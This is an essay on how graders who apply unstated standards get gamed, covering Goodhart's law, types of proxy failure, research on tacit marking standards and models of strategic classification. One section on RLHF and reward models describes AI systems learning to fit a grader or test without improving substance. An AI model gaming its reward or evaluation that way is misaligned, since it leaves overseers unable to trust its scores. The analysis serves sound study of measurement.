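# How graders who cannot state their standards are gamed

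## Graders, proxies and the argument that graders will be gamed

A magazine editor may accept essays for their "insight" without being able to define insight. Teachers marking essays, experts authenticating paintings and people rating a chatbot's answers also often apply standards they cannot fully state. Other people can study what these judges accept, and may learn to produce work that only looks good.

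Suppose a writer wants to sell to this editor. She asks for insight in her guidelines but gives no further help, so he reads the forty essays she accepted most recently. Most of them open with a small personal scene, overturn a common belief about a third of the way in, borrow one term from an unrelated science and end on a short, quiet sentence. His next essay does all of this, whether or not it contains an insight.

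The editor is a *grader*, a person or model whose verdict decides whether work gains acceptance, a reward or a rank. The writer is a *contributor*, as is anyone who submits work to a grader, whether a student, an employee or an AI system. The editor's *standard* is everything she applies in reaching a verdict, including parts she could not put into words or has never tried to. The forty essays are *exemplars*, accepted or praised work that contributors study to learn what a grader wants. Insight is the *substance*, the quality she wants to detect. The personal scene and the borrowed term are *surface markers*, features that sway the grader and usually accompany substance, but that a writer can produce without it. The editor would have had little reason to warm to personal scenes if the essays containing them had been no more insightful than the rest.

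*Gaming* a grader means getting a better verdict without improving the substance of the work. A writer can do this without bad intent, and may sincerely believe he is learning to be insightful.

Justice Potter Stewart of the United States Supreme Court famously admitted to having a standard like the editor's. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the Court had to decide whether Louis Malle's film *The Lovers* was obscene, and so outside the constitutional protection of speech. Stewart thought that only "hard-core pornography" fell outside that protection. He declined to define the phrase, writing that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so", but he added, "I know it when I see it", and found that this film was not it. Some commentators have praised his candour and others have called the test arbitrary. In 1973 the Court adopted a three-part written test, but its last part still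 requires somebody to judge whether a work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A film distributor who wanted to satisfy Stewart could have done what the writer did and watched the films that had passed.

### Goodhart's law

The editor cares about insight but acts on her impression of it. Her impression is a *proxy*, a stand-in for what one cares about. The best-known claim about what happens to proxies under pressure is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist and former chief adviser to the Bank of England.

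Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks adopted targets for the money stock to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure (the "monetary aggregate") that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person blog post that appears to reproduce Goodhart's own account, describes how many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted.

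Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia credits with the first reference to it. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The blog post describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Finance has an obvious mechanism for the collapse. McIntyre (2000), a short note on the law's history, quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If the authorities restrain one kind of deposit, banks can offer customers another that does the same job but isn't counted. The first-person account also describes a failing by the authorities. They like to show that they have met the targets they set, and may hold back when they notice that someone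 is manipulating the result. An editor who has built her magazine's reputation on insight has a similar reason not to examine too closely what she has already printed.

Some evidence from the following decade fits the law. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, cites a comparison of several developed economies in which the targeted aggregate in each country behaved differently from the untargeted ones. People may have been responding to the target, but the banks had also chosen aggregates with good records. A good record is usually part luck, so the targeted aggregates would probably have done somewhat worse later even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The discussion paper also adds a condition that popular versions of the law omit. Changing habits takes effort, so people may not respond to a small change of policy, but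 they may respond to a long run of small changes or to an innovation that makes adapting easier.

Other writers applied the law outside economics. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) stated it as a rule that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, on the auditing of British universities, supplied the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the 2.1, the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more they come to expect one. Examiners decide that class largely by judging exam scripts, so Strathern was already applying the law to judgments as well as to counts.

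### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of the failures that Strathern's sentence covers. In its basic model, someone cannot act directly on her goal, G, so she accepts whatever scores at least c on a proxy, M. The editor fits this model well. G is how insightful an essay is, M is how insightful it seems to her, and c is how insightful it must seem before she accepts it. The paper is about metrics, so extending the model to a person's impression is an inference. If it holds, all four variants can affect a verdict, though the causal one does so only when the grader does more than judge.

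*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If M is G plus random error, choosing high values of M also means choosing errors that happen to be positive. Suppose insight follows a normal distribution across essays, and the editor's errors are independent of it, average zero and have the same spread. An essay that seems to her two units better than average is then, in expectation, only one unit better. This happens with any imperfect grader, even if contributors do nothing to cause it.

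*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy proved reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The editor formed her taste on essays with one or two striking turns, so if an essay has one in every paragraph, her being impressed may mean something different.

*Causal* failure occurs only when the person who relies on a proxy intervenes in whatever produces it. For example, someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to build a great many windmills will slow the wind. Accepting and rejecting essays is only selection, so this variant does not affect the editor until she starts, say, a workshop on how to open an essay. Her pupils' openings then improve whether or not their ideas do, and a good opening becomes a poorer guide to the rest of the essay. Manheim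 and Garrabrant describe a similar case in which a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, after which their scores on two different tests will probably agree less closely than before.

The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with his own goals, such as the writer who studies the forty essays. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one form of it with Campbell's law, the claim that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Another form is named after a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. In the formal version of this "cobra effect", the reward gives the second party a reason to care about M. He then finds another cause of M, one that was constant or unobserved when the relationship looked sound, and increases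 it. Surface markers fit this description. The editor could safely rely on a personal scene while writers included one only when they had something to say about it. Once a fee depends on her impression, a writer can add a scene even if he has nothing to say about it.

The model omits one difference between a verdict and a number. A bank that wants to get around a monetary target can look up which deposits count, but the writer has to infer M from the editor's decisions. The editor can also change her mind about what impresses her without announcing it.

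### Approval as a training signal

AI developers use graders of this kind both to train their systems and to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what people rate highly. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions to score the many answers that training requires. A model judge is a language model used as a grader, for instance to pick the better of two answers to the same question. In all these arrangements, the AI system is the contributor, and the grader is a human rater, a reward model or a model judge. Raters may have instructions, but the instructions rarely cover everything that makes a rater prefer one answer to another.

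An AI system can learn to score well without reading exemplars as the writer does. It produces an answer, receives a score, and changes slightly in the direction of higher scores, many times over. In their summer 2026 essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that this removes a delay that used to protect measures. Volkswagen's engineers had to understand the emissions test before they could write software that recognised it and changed how the car ran. With an AI model, they argue, nobody has to work out how the evaluation functions, and the model can come to fit the test without anyone directing it to. They write mainly about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and describe them as direct inputs to the reward that a model optimises. That is too strong as a general description, since a benchmark only has this role if developers train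 on it or use its results to guide their work. It does describe a reward model, whose score is the training signal.

### The argument

The case that graders like the editor will be gamed rests on four premises.

1. A grader's verdict responds partly to surface markers.
2. Markers alone cost less to produce than substance.
3. Contributors can learn the markers from accepted work, although nobody states them.
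4. Neither leaving the standard unstated nor writing it down stops them.

The conclusion is that, as contributors learn, the verdict becomes weaker evidence of substance.

Each premise rules out a way the editor could avoid being gamed. If she responded only to insight, a writer could add personal scenes all year without affecting her decisions. If markers were as hard to produce as insight, he would have no reason to prefer them, and studying the exemplars would benefit both him and the magazine. If he could not discover which features sway her, her weakness for them would be hard to exploit. The fourth premise concerns the two remedies a worried editor is likely to consider. She can say nothing about what she wants and hope that contributors cannot tailor their work to standards they have not seen. Or she can publish a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often with points attached, and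 hold everybody to it.

The second premise needs a little sharpening before it can carry its share. It is not enough for markers to be cheaper, because an essay with markers and no insight will presumably fail more often. Let w be the fee, p the chance of acceptance and c the cost of writing the essay, with subscript s for an essay with substance and m for one with markers alone. A writer who cares only about money does better with markers when

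c_s − c_m > w(p_s − p_m),

that is, when the labour he saves is worth more than the expected fee he gives up. With a fee of £500, and acceptance rates of 80 per cent for insightful essays and 50 per cent for those with markers alone, he gives up £150. Gaming pays if having an actual insight would have cost him more than £150 worth of extra time. Plenty of writers care about things besides money, and the argument does not need all of them to give in.

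An invented example can also show what "weaker evidence" means. Suppose 100 essays arrive, 20 of them insightful, and the editor accepts 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Two thirds of the essays she accepts are insightful, and an insightful essay is eight times as likely to get in as one without insight. Now suppose 40 of the 80 weaker contributors learn the markers, and she accepts half of their essays while accepting the rest at the same rates as before. She takes 16 insightful essays, 20 that have only the markers, and 4 others. Only two fifths of the essays she accepts are now insightful, and an insightful essay is less than three times as likely to get in as one without insight.

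She is as good a reader as she was before, since she would give any particular essay the same verdict and still accepts 16 of the 20 insightful ones. But if the magazine has room for only 24 essays and she cannot rank the 40 that impressed her, she will print fewer than ten insightful essays on average, down from 16.

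## Standards that graders can apply but cannot state

The argument's first premise is that a grader's verdict depends partly on surface markers. The obvious way to check this is to ask the grader, but the magazine editor cannot say what she responds to. She could be unable to say for several reasons, and they have different consequences for anyone who wants to sell her an essay.

A grader's standard may be *tacit*, meaning that she can apply it but cannot fully state it. Or she may know what she wants but keep it to herself, either because she expects writers to abuse the information or because it would embarrass her (for example, if she prefers famous names). Her standard may form only as she reads, so she has nothing to state until she has read some essays. Or she may have no stable standard, and her grades depend on her mood and on whatever she read just before.

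To help tell these cases apart, one can compare a grader's verdicts with those of other graders, compare them with her own verdicts on a second reading, or fit a formula to her past verdicts and see whether it predicts new ones. The formula might be a weighted sum of simple features, such as an essay's length and number of examples.

| The editor's standard is | Other editors with her background | Her verdicts on a second reading, once she has forgotten the first | A formula fitted to her past verdicts |
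|---|---|---|---|
| tacit | mostly agree with her | mostly match the first ones | predicts new verdicts fairly well |
| known but withheld | mostly agree with her if she shows them her private notes | mostly match the first ones | predicts new verdicts fairly well |
| taking shape as she reads | agree with her more once they have read the same essays | change for the early essays, much less for the late ones | fails if fitted to early verdicts, works if fitted to late ones |
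| unstable | agree with her little more than chance would produce | differ from the first ones in no particular direction | predicts very little |

Verdicts alone cannot show whether a standard is tacit or withheld. To find out, somebody would have to persuade the editor to write a private guide for an assistant. The assistant should be able to reproduce her choices if she has only been withholding her standard, but if it is tacit, he will pick the wrong essays even though he follows the guide faithfully.

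Agreement is also easy to overrate. Suppose two editors each accept 20 per cent of submissions. If both decided at random, they would both accept 4 per cent of the essays and both reject 64 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent without having read a word. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two graders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Editors who agree on 80 per cent of essays have a kappa of about 0.38. Each of them still rejects half of what the other accepts.

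Two editors who disagree may each have a stable standard of her own, but we can only tell by having each editor score the same essays twice. Second readings also show how well a formula could predict an editor's scores. Suppose her score for an essay is a fixed reaction to it plus an error that varies from day to day. If her scores on two readings have a correlation of r, then no formula based on the essays can account for more than a share r of the variance in her scores. If r is 0.5, a formula that accounts for 45 per cent of the variance has captured nearly everything consistent in her judgment. A formula that accounts for much less may simply be measuring the wrong features.

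### Knowing without telling

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. "There are things that we know but cannot tell", he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He knew how to ride a bicycle, for example, but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. Another of his examples, recognising a face, is closer to grading. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd without being able to say which features they went by.

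Polanyi's explanation depends on a difference between what we attend to and what we rely on while attending to it. Someone reading an essay attends to its argument, but relies on the order of the sentences, the choice of examples and much else that she isn't thinking about. Polanyi held that we can say what we attend to, but are uncertain or entirely ignorant about what we only rely on. Looking harder does not always help, because turning our whole attention to one of these particulars destroys its meaning. If he is right, the editor can truthfully report that an essay struck her as insightful, but may have little idea why.

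An attentive outsider can name parts of a skill that the person who has it cannot put into words. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine and had trouble mechanising the kneading, which takes a baker years to perfect. Ikuko Tanaka, who worked on the software, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After imitating him for a time, she noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. After a year of trials, the team had a prototype that did the same.

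University marking is a good place to look for tacit standards, because British universities have spent decades trying to write theirs down. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while each marked two essays or similar written assignments by their own students. In almost every case the lecturer reached an overall judgment and turned it into a mark. None gave marks to separate elements and combined the results.

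The lecturers usually noticed things in the script, placed it in a grade band, and then looked for reasons and settled on an exact number. Some did not look for reasons. One had been thinking "all the way through" that an essay was an upper second, and turned to the faculty's table of criteria only when he began to wonder whether it was a first. Four of the 12 lecturers had no written criteria to hand, and two more had them but did not use them to decide the grade. Only one read the criteria before starting.

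The lecturers without documents didn't seem to miss them. One said he used a private scale of words, in which "satisfactory" meant a mark in the 40s and "sound" a mark in the 50s. A student who knew this scale could convert the words to marks but still wouldn't know what makes an essay "sound".

These findings are what one would expect of a tacit standard, but each lecturer marked different scripts, so the study could not test whether they would have agreed with one another. In *'You can see the quality in front of your eyes'*, a later review of research on academic standards, Bloxham cites Suellen Shay's finding that markers said they could not use a rubric and found it hard to explain what they were doing. Bloxham also cites newer work in which lecturers seem to have absorbed written criteria into their personal standards. The part of a standard that markers cannot state may therefore shrink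 or change as universities keep giving them written criteria.

McGrath and Donaghue (2025), in *Tacit Knowledge and a Mysterious Code*, collected 50 marking rubrics from one British university and looked for criteria about academic writing. Even with a broad definition that included grammar, structure, referencing and clarity, they found a separate writing criterion in only 19. They attribute the problems they found in these rubrics to tacit knowledge. Lecturers mostly learnt to write by taking part in their disciplines, and may lack the words to tell students what they expect. But a lecturer might also leave writing out of a rubric because she doesn't intend to mark it, or because she thinks its importance is obvious. An omitted criterion is evidence of a tacit standard only if the writing still affects the marks.

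Standards that graders withhold are even harder to detect, because graders may withhold them from researchers too. In the study by Bloxham and colleagues, a third of the lecturers knew whose work they were marking, but they said almost nothing about the students while they marked. They may have ignored what they knew, but the researchers point out that the lecturers also knew they were being recorded.

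### When graders are wrong about their own reasons

When a grader does explain her verdict, her explanation may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described a supposed consumer survey in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by to inspect four identical pairs of nylon stockings and say which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left.

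The interviewers then asked people why they had chosen as they did, and nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no. Most gave the interviewer a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman.

Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers are used to looking around before they commit, which favours whatever they see last. The survey shows that something unrelated to quality can strongly affect a judgment of quality without the judge knowing it. Since the stockings did not differ, quality cannot explain the preference for the pair on the right. Position on a table is not quite a surface marker, though, because it does not usually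 accompany quality.

People also make the opposite mistake of crediting a feature that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. An editor who tells a writer that his opening scene won her over could be making the same mistake, and the writer may keep adding such scenes even though they don't help.

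Students who had not read the missing passages predicted almost the same effects that the others claimed to have felt. Nisbett and Wilson took this kind of result to mean that people explain their judgments by consulting a theory about what would plausibly influence a person, rather than by observing the actual causes. Their explanations are correct when the theory happens to be correct. On this account, the editor's explanation of why she accepted an essay is about as reliable as a guess by somebody else who has read it.

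These studies do not show how often people misreport their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson, by their own account, chose situations in which they expected people to do so. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Critics soon objected that several studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of one showed people had some access to their reasons. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet could find no empirical programme that continued its work.

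A more recent paper, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that sceptics about introspection have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. Introspection is supposed to reveal the process, so a shopper who misses a cause of her choice of stockings has not necessarily failed at introspecting. This may well be right, but it would not help the editor much. People can game her verdicts by exploiting whatever causes them, and she could know accurately what deciding felt like while knowing nothing about those causes.

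The lecturers who thought aloud often remarked on small technical faults, such as missing apostrophes or quotations in the wrong typeface. One complained that a student had used the space bar instead of the tab key, which looked "really unprofessional", but said that it would not affect the marks much. Bloxham and colleagues were inclined to believe such assurances and concluded that surface features were not a major criterion, though they conceded that this was difficult to judge from the transcripts. But people also confidently denied that position had affected their choice of stockings, so a marker's assurance is weak evidence.

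Some lecturers did admit that presentation affected their marks. One said that the absence of a bibliography "seriously limits the mark" of work that was otherwise first class. Another could not give an upper second because of consistently poor expression. Whether these count as surface faults depends on what the mark is for, since clear expression may be part of what a degree in English literature certifies. Thinking aloud may also have made the lecturers more preoccupied with presentation than usual. Bloxham and colleagues cite an experiment in which thinking aloud drew people's attention to the surface characteristics of stories and away from deeper similarities between them.

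### Standards that form during the grading

Sometimes a grader cannot state her standard because she hasn't finished making it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found this among people designing automatic checks for language model outputs. Their tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, either as short programs or as instructions for a model judge. The user grades a sample of outputs by hand, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those grades.

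Users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen.

Someone who grades summaries of medical records might begin by asking for accuracy and brevity, then find that the ninth summary is accurate and brief but leaves out the patient's allergy. She now has a third criterion, which she would have endorsed from the start if anyone had suggested it, and she may want to recheck the first eight summaries.

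Similarly, one of the lecturers had spent about an hour on each of several weak scripts, trying to work out what the students had done, and "it wasn't until I got a good one that I realised" what had gone wrong. Two thirds of the lecturers compared scripts with other students' work as they marked. After reading a second, poorer essay, one decided he had been too hard on the first and widened the gap between their marks. Bloxham and colleagues warn that they may have encouraged such comparisons by asking lecturers to mark two scripts in one sitting. Still, they suspect that every new batch of scripts leads markers to refine their standards a little.

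Both studies are qualitative, so they show that standards change during grading but not how much, or whether they ever settle. Regrading would help measure this. A researcher could hide the early grades and give the grader the same work again at the end, mixed with new work. If she has been discovering what she wants, she should now be able to name the criteria behind most of her changes, and a third round should produce few more. If the third round produces as many changes as the second, her standards probably aren't settling.

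### Disagreement and instability

There is plenty of evidence that university markers disagree. Den Outer, Bloxham and colleagues (2015) examined the scores that a group of academic historians gave on individual qualities, and identified five factors in the use of criteria that contribute to inconsistent marking. They think markers who discuss their standards may agree more closely. But they also think decisions at this level are so "complex, intuitive and tacit that variability is inevitable", and that universities should tell students this.

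The word "tacit" in that verdict covers two possibilities. Each historian may have a stable standard that differs from the others', or some of them may have no stable standard. Shay, whom Bloxham quotes in the review, takes the first view, saying that differences between markers are not "error" but an inescapable result of the perspectives they bring. If so, a marker who grades the same essay again a year later should give it much the same mark. We cannot tell whether he would from disagreement between markers.

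If a tutor such as Dr Jones has a stable standard of his own, a student can learn what he likes, though this may not help her with Dr Smith. If his marks are mostly noise, she cannot game them, but writing a better essay won't reliably raise her mark either. A university that relied on unpredictable marking to prevent gaming would therefore make its degrees poor evidence of the quality of its students' work.

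A tutor who marks essays by comparing them can seem less consistent than he is. If he gives an essay 62 in a weak batch and 57 in a strong one, he may still be ranking the essays in the same order. It would therefore be fairer to judge his consistency by his rankings than by his marks.

### What essay scores follow

Carl Brigham, who later developed the Scholastic Aptitude Test, was unhappy with how poorly readers of the College Board's admissions essays agreed with one another. Candidates could choose among several open questions and had an hour to write. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* describes how examiners after the Second World War got much better agreement by giving everyone the same question, scoring the answers on a single scale with a rubric, and severely limiting the time.

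Perelman thinks that the readers of these tests agree largely because they all reward length. As part of his evidence, he quotes Attali and Burstein, who develop automated scoring. They reported in 2006 that a program that uses only an essay's length could agree with human scores almost as well as human readers agree with one another, and concluded that agreement alone does not make a scoring system valid. The same applies to human readers. If a program that measures only length can nearly match a second reader, agreement between two readers is weak evidence that they have both recognised good writing.

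How closely essay scores track length depends heavily on the test. Perelman combined figures from College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and assessments he had given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When students had 25 minutes to write, length accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 to 0.77. The share was roughly 20 per cent when they had an hour and 10 per cent or less when they had 72 hours.

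Perelman argues that students can't say much in 25 minutes about a subject they may never have thought about, so their essays differ mainly in length. When writers have time to think, the essays differ in more important ways, and readers respond to those differences. If he is right, the problem lies more with 25-minute tests than with readers. But he was making a case against automated scoring, and the figures come from different tests taken by different students, so the extra time may not explain the whole decline.

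He also cites Norton's (1990) study of untimed psychology essays, in which length accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the variance in marks, a correlation of about 0.13. But these essays had a limit of 1,250 words. If nearly everyone wrote close to the limit, length could not account for much of the variance, however much the markers preferred long essays.

Norton analysed essays by 98 first-year students and then interviewed the six tutors who had marked them. Students who had spent more time on the essay and used more books got higher marks, as did essays that cited more references and contained a larger proportion of research-based content. Yet when the tutors described what they looked for, they were more concerned with argument than with content. The students were more concerned with content, and seem to have had a reasonable idea of what would raise their marks.

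The tutors could have marked purely on argument, as they said, and their marks would still have risen with the number of references. An essay needs evidence to argue from, and a student who has read eight books has more of it than one who has read two. Conscientious students probably also argue better. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the tutors fooled themselves, as the people choosing stockings did.

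### Testing what a correlation means

The same defence can be made for length. Good essays are often longer, because developing an idea takes space, so a reader who gave longer essays higher scores may simply have been rewarding better essays. Such correlations do not establish the first premise by themselves.

A tutor who gives higher marks to essays with more references may be responding to the argument, if well-argued essays happen to have more references. Or he may be responding to the references themselves, and his marks are accurate because essays with more references tend to be well argued. While students write honestly, he may give the same marks in either case. If they start adding references that they haven't read, their marks will rise only if he responds to references. So even if better essays really do have more references, students could still find it easy to game his marks.

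One way to separate the accounts is to measure the argument independently. A panel of specialists could spend a day on each essay, check its sources and give it a *slow verdict*, a judgment made with enough time, expertise and evidence to assess the substance. A researcher could then fit

V = a + bS + cM + e,

where V is the tutor's mark, S the slow verdict, M the number of references and e whatever is left over. If c is clearly above zero, then among essays of equal quality according to the panel, those with more references get higher marks.

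The panel will make mistakes too, and these can bias c. Suppose the panel misses some of the quality in certain essays, and those essays tend to have more references. If the tutor notices that quality and rewards it, c will include some of the reward, so it will be above zero even if the tutor never looked at the bibliography. The bias grows as the panel becomes less accurate.

An experiment avoids this difficulty by changing only the references. The experimenter could take 100 essays and make a second version of each with five irrelevant references added, which a specialist would confirm contribute nothing. Each tutor would then mark a random selection of originals and altered versions, but never both versions of the same essay. Any average difference in marks beyond what chance would produce comes from the added references. A third set of versions, with the original references but a step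 missing from the argument, would show how much the tutors respond to what they say they care about.

Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful of his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who disliked him got the causes backwards. They insisted that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated his accent.

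The teacher's warmth changed how students rated his accent, even though the accent was the same. But warmth may be a real merit in a teacher, so the result does not show that students are wrong to rate a warm teacher's teaching highly. Testing that requires keeping a lecture's content fixed, varying the delivery, and measuring what students learn. A livelier delivery is part of teaching well if it raises test scores as well as ratings, but if it raises only the ratings, a lecturer can use it to game them.

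Experiments of this kind also measure the size of an effect, which matters as much as whether it exists. A sensible student will probably add five irrelevant references if they raise her grade by five marks, but not if they raise it by only a tenth of a mark.

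## The difference between substance and its surface markers

The experiment with added references is one example of a general *intervention test*, in which we change a feature of the work without changing its substance and see whether the grader's verdict changes.

A feature that usually accompanies substance is a surface marker if it changes the grader's verdict in this test. Nobody could run the test unless a writer could produce the feature without the substance, so that doesn't need a separate check.

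The result holds only for a particular grader and kind of work. References may sway a tutor when he marks history essays but not when he marks translations. Researchers can test real graders with matched pairs of works, but someone must first define what counts as substance.

### What to hold fixed

Suppose a consultant adds headings, a summary and a table of pressure limits to a dense report on a pumping station, without changing the facts, and the client likes the new version better. If the client wants to know whether the station is safe, the layout is a surface marker, because it doesn't make the safety calculations any sounder. But for a night-shift engineer who needs to find one pressure limit quickly, the table is part of what makes the report good. Timing her with each version could confirm this.

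Citations are harder, because the substance may lie outside the text. Two students might hand in the same list of twelve sources, one after reading them all and the other after copying the list from a review article. If the list is there to help readers check the essay's claims, the copy works just as well, provided the sources support those claims. If it is there to show that the student knows the literature, the copy is a marker without the substance. The tutor could find out who had read the sources by questioning the students, but not by looking at the lists.

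For some kinds of writing, readers need the author to have read the sources. People value a survey paper, which reviews the research in a field, because its author has compared the sources and worked out how they fit together. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) says that suspected AI-generated surveys often lack this synthesis and frequently contain citation anomalies.

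Elegance in a proof can be either substance or a marker. A clumsy proof establishes a theorem as well as an elegant one does. Replacing four pages of cases with "the rest follow by symmetry" makes a proof more elegant, but it also makes the proof wrong if the cases are not symmetrical, so a referee who relaxes on reading that phrase is responding to a marker.

Mathematicians may want a proof to explain why a result is true as well as establish that it is. For example, you can prove by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n². You can also prove it by arranging dots in a square, where each new odd number adds an L-shaped border. Both arguments are valid, but the second makes it easier to see why the result is true, and a referee who prefers it for that reason is responding to substance.

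Style in a poem is the hardest case because it often can't be changed on its own. A prose paraphrase of a Keats ode may preserve most of its statements, but few readers would say it preserves the poem. The intervention test is inconclusive when changing the feature also changes the substance.

It may still be possible to test whether a single surface device sways a grader. An experimenter could break a newspaper paragraph into short lines and see whether a poetry editor likes it better. If she does, the poem-like appearance may have misled her, or the line breaks may have made her hear the sentences differently, which is one reason poets use them. To tell which happened, she would have to say what she wants from a poem, and she cannot fully do so if her standard is tacit. She could instead reread the piece on several days to see whether she still likes it, which would at least give her a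 more considered judgment to compare with her first.

### Gaming and improvement

In the intervention test, an experimenter changes the work. A contributor who learns that a feature is rewarded changes what he does, which can also affect the substance. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) separates gaming from improvement by whether the contributor's change affects the substance.

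They describe a software company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants realise this and contribute more. If contributing does not build skill, they are gaming the filter, because they look better to the company without becoming more skilled. If people learn to program by contributing, the applicants improve, and both their skill and the company's opinion of them rise. The company's old records could look the same in either case, since they would show only that skilled people contribute more.

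Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a decision rule f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the quality the decision-maker cares about and E is the average over everyone. They say that f encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Since this is an average, a rule can encourage improvement overall even though many applicants only polish their CVs.

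For the magazine editor, Y is how insightful an essay is. Some writers may include a personal scene because the experience gave them their idea, in which case adding a scene to another essay won't make it more insightful. But looking for a scene may also make a writer check whether his idea fits his own experience, which could improve the idea.

It would be natural to conclude that the editor should reward only features that cause insight. Miller and colleagues give an example in which this is unnecessary. Suppose X causes quality Y, and Y causes a visible feature Z, with some noise at each step. The grader rewards only Z. Raising X by a and Z by b costs a contributor

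½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²),

where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. His best response is to raise Z by C₁₁ and X by −C₁₂, so quality also changes by −C₁₂. If C₁₁ is 1.25, C₂₂ is 1 and C₁₂ is −0.5, he raises Z by 1.25 and quality rises by 0.5. If C₁₂ is +0.5, he still raises Z by 1.25, but quality falls by 0.5.

The sign of C₁₂ shows whether working on substance and its surface markers together saves effort or adds to it. A student may find it easier to cite twelve books convincingly after reading them than to fake the citations, and a tutor who rewards citations will then get more reading. If a tool later makes convincing citations available on request, a tutor who still rewards them may get less reading.

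This makes good incentives hard to design from past work alone. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a general method for finding rules that encourage improvement could use it to work out the direction of cause and effect among linked variables. Observational data generally can't settle that direction, though experiments can. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Good incentives remain possible, but the editor is unlikely to find them just by studying the essays she has already accepted.

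A rule based on causes may also remain more accurate when contributors adapt to it. In the models in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), rules that use causal features have bounded error as people change their behaviour, while rules that exploit spurious correlations risk being gamed.

### Where a contributor spends his effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a grader can choose a scoring rule that makes people work on what she cares about. In their main example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. A student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which raises both scores.

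Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to both. Studying raises each score more slowly, but matching an hour of it takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying. If the test and the homework count equally, studying adds 2 points to the final grade per hour, while cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for more than two thirds of the grade, cheating raises the grade fastest.

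The teacher can find weights that make the student study only if

s_T/c_T + s_W/c_W ≥ 1,

where s_T and s_W are the effects of an hour's study on the test and the homework, and c_T and c_W are the effects of an hour's cheating and copying. Here the sum is 4/3. If a new tool raised both 3s to 5, the sum would fall to 0.8, and the student would do best not to study at all, whatever the weights.

A more complex scoring formula would not help. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can produce a given pattern of effort, a weighted sum can too. The teacher would have to change what she observes, perhaps by supervising the test. Their model also assumes that she knows how effort turns into scores, and the editor lacks that knowledge about insight.

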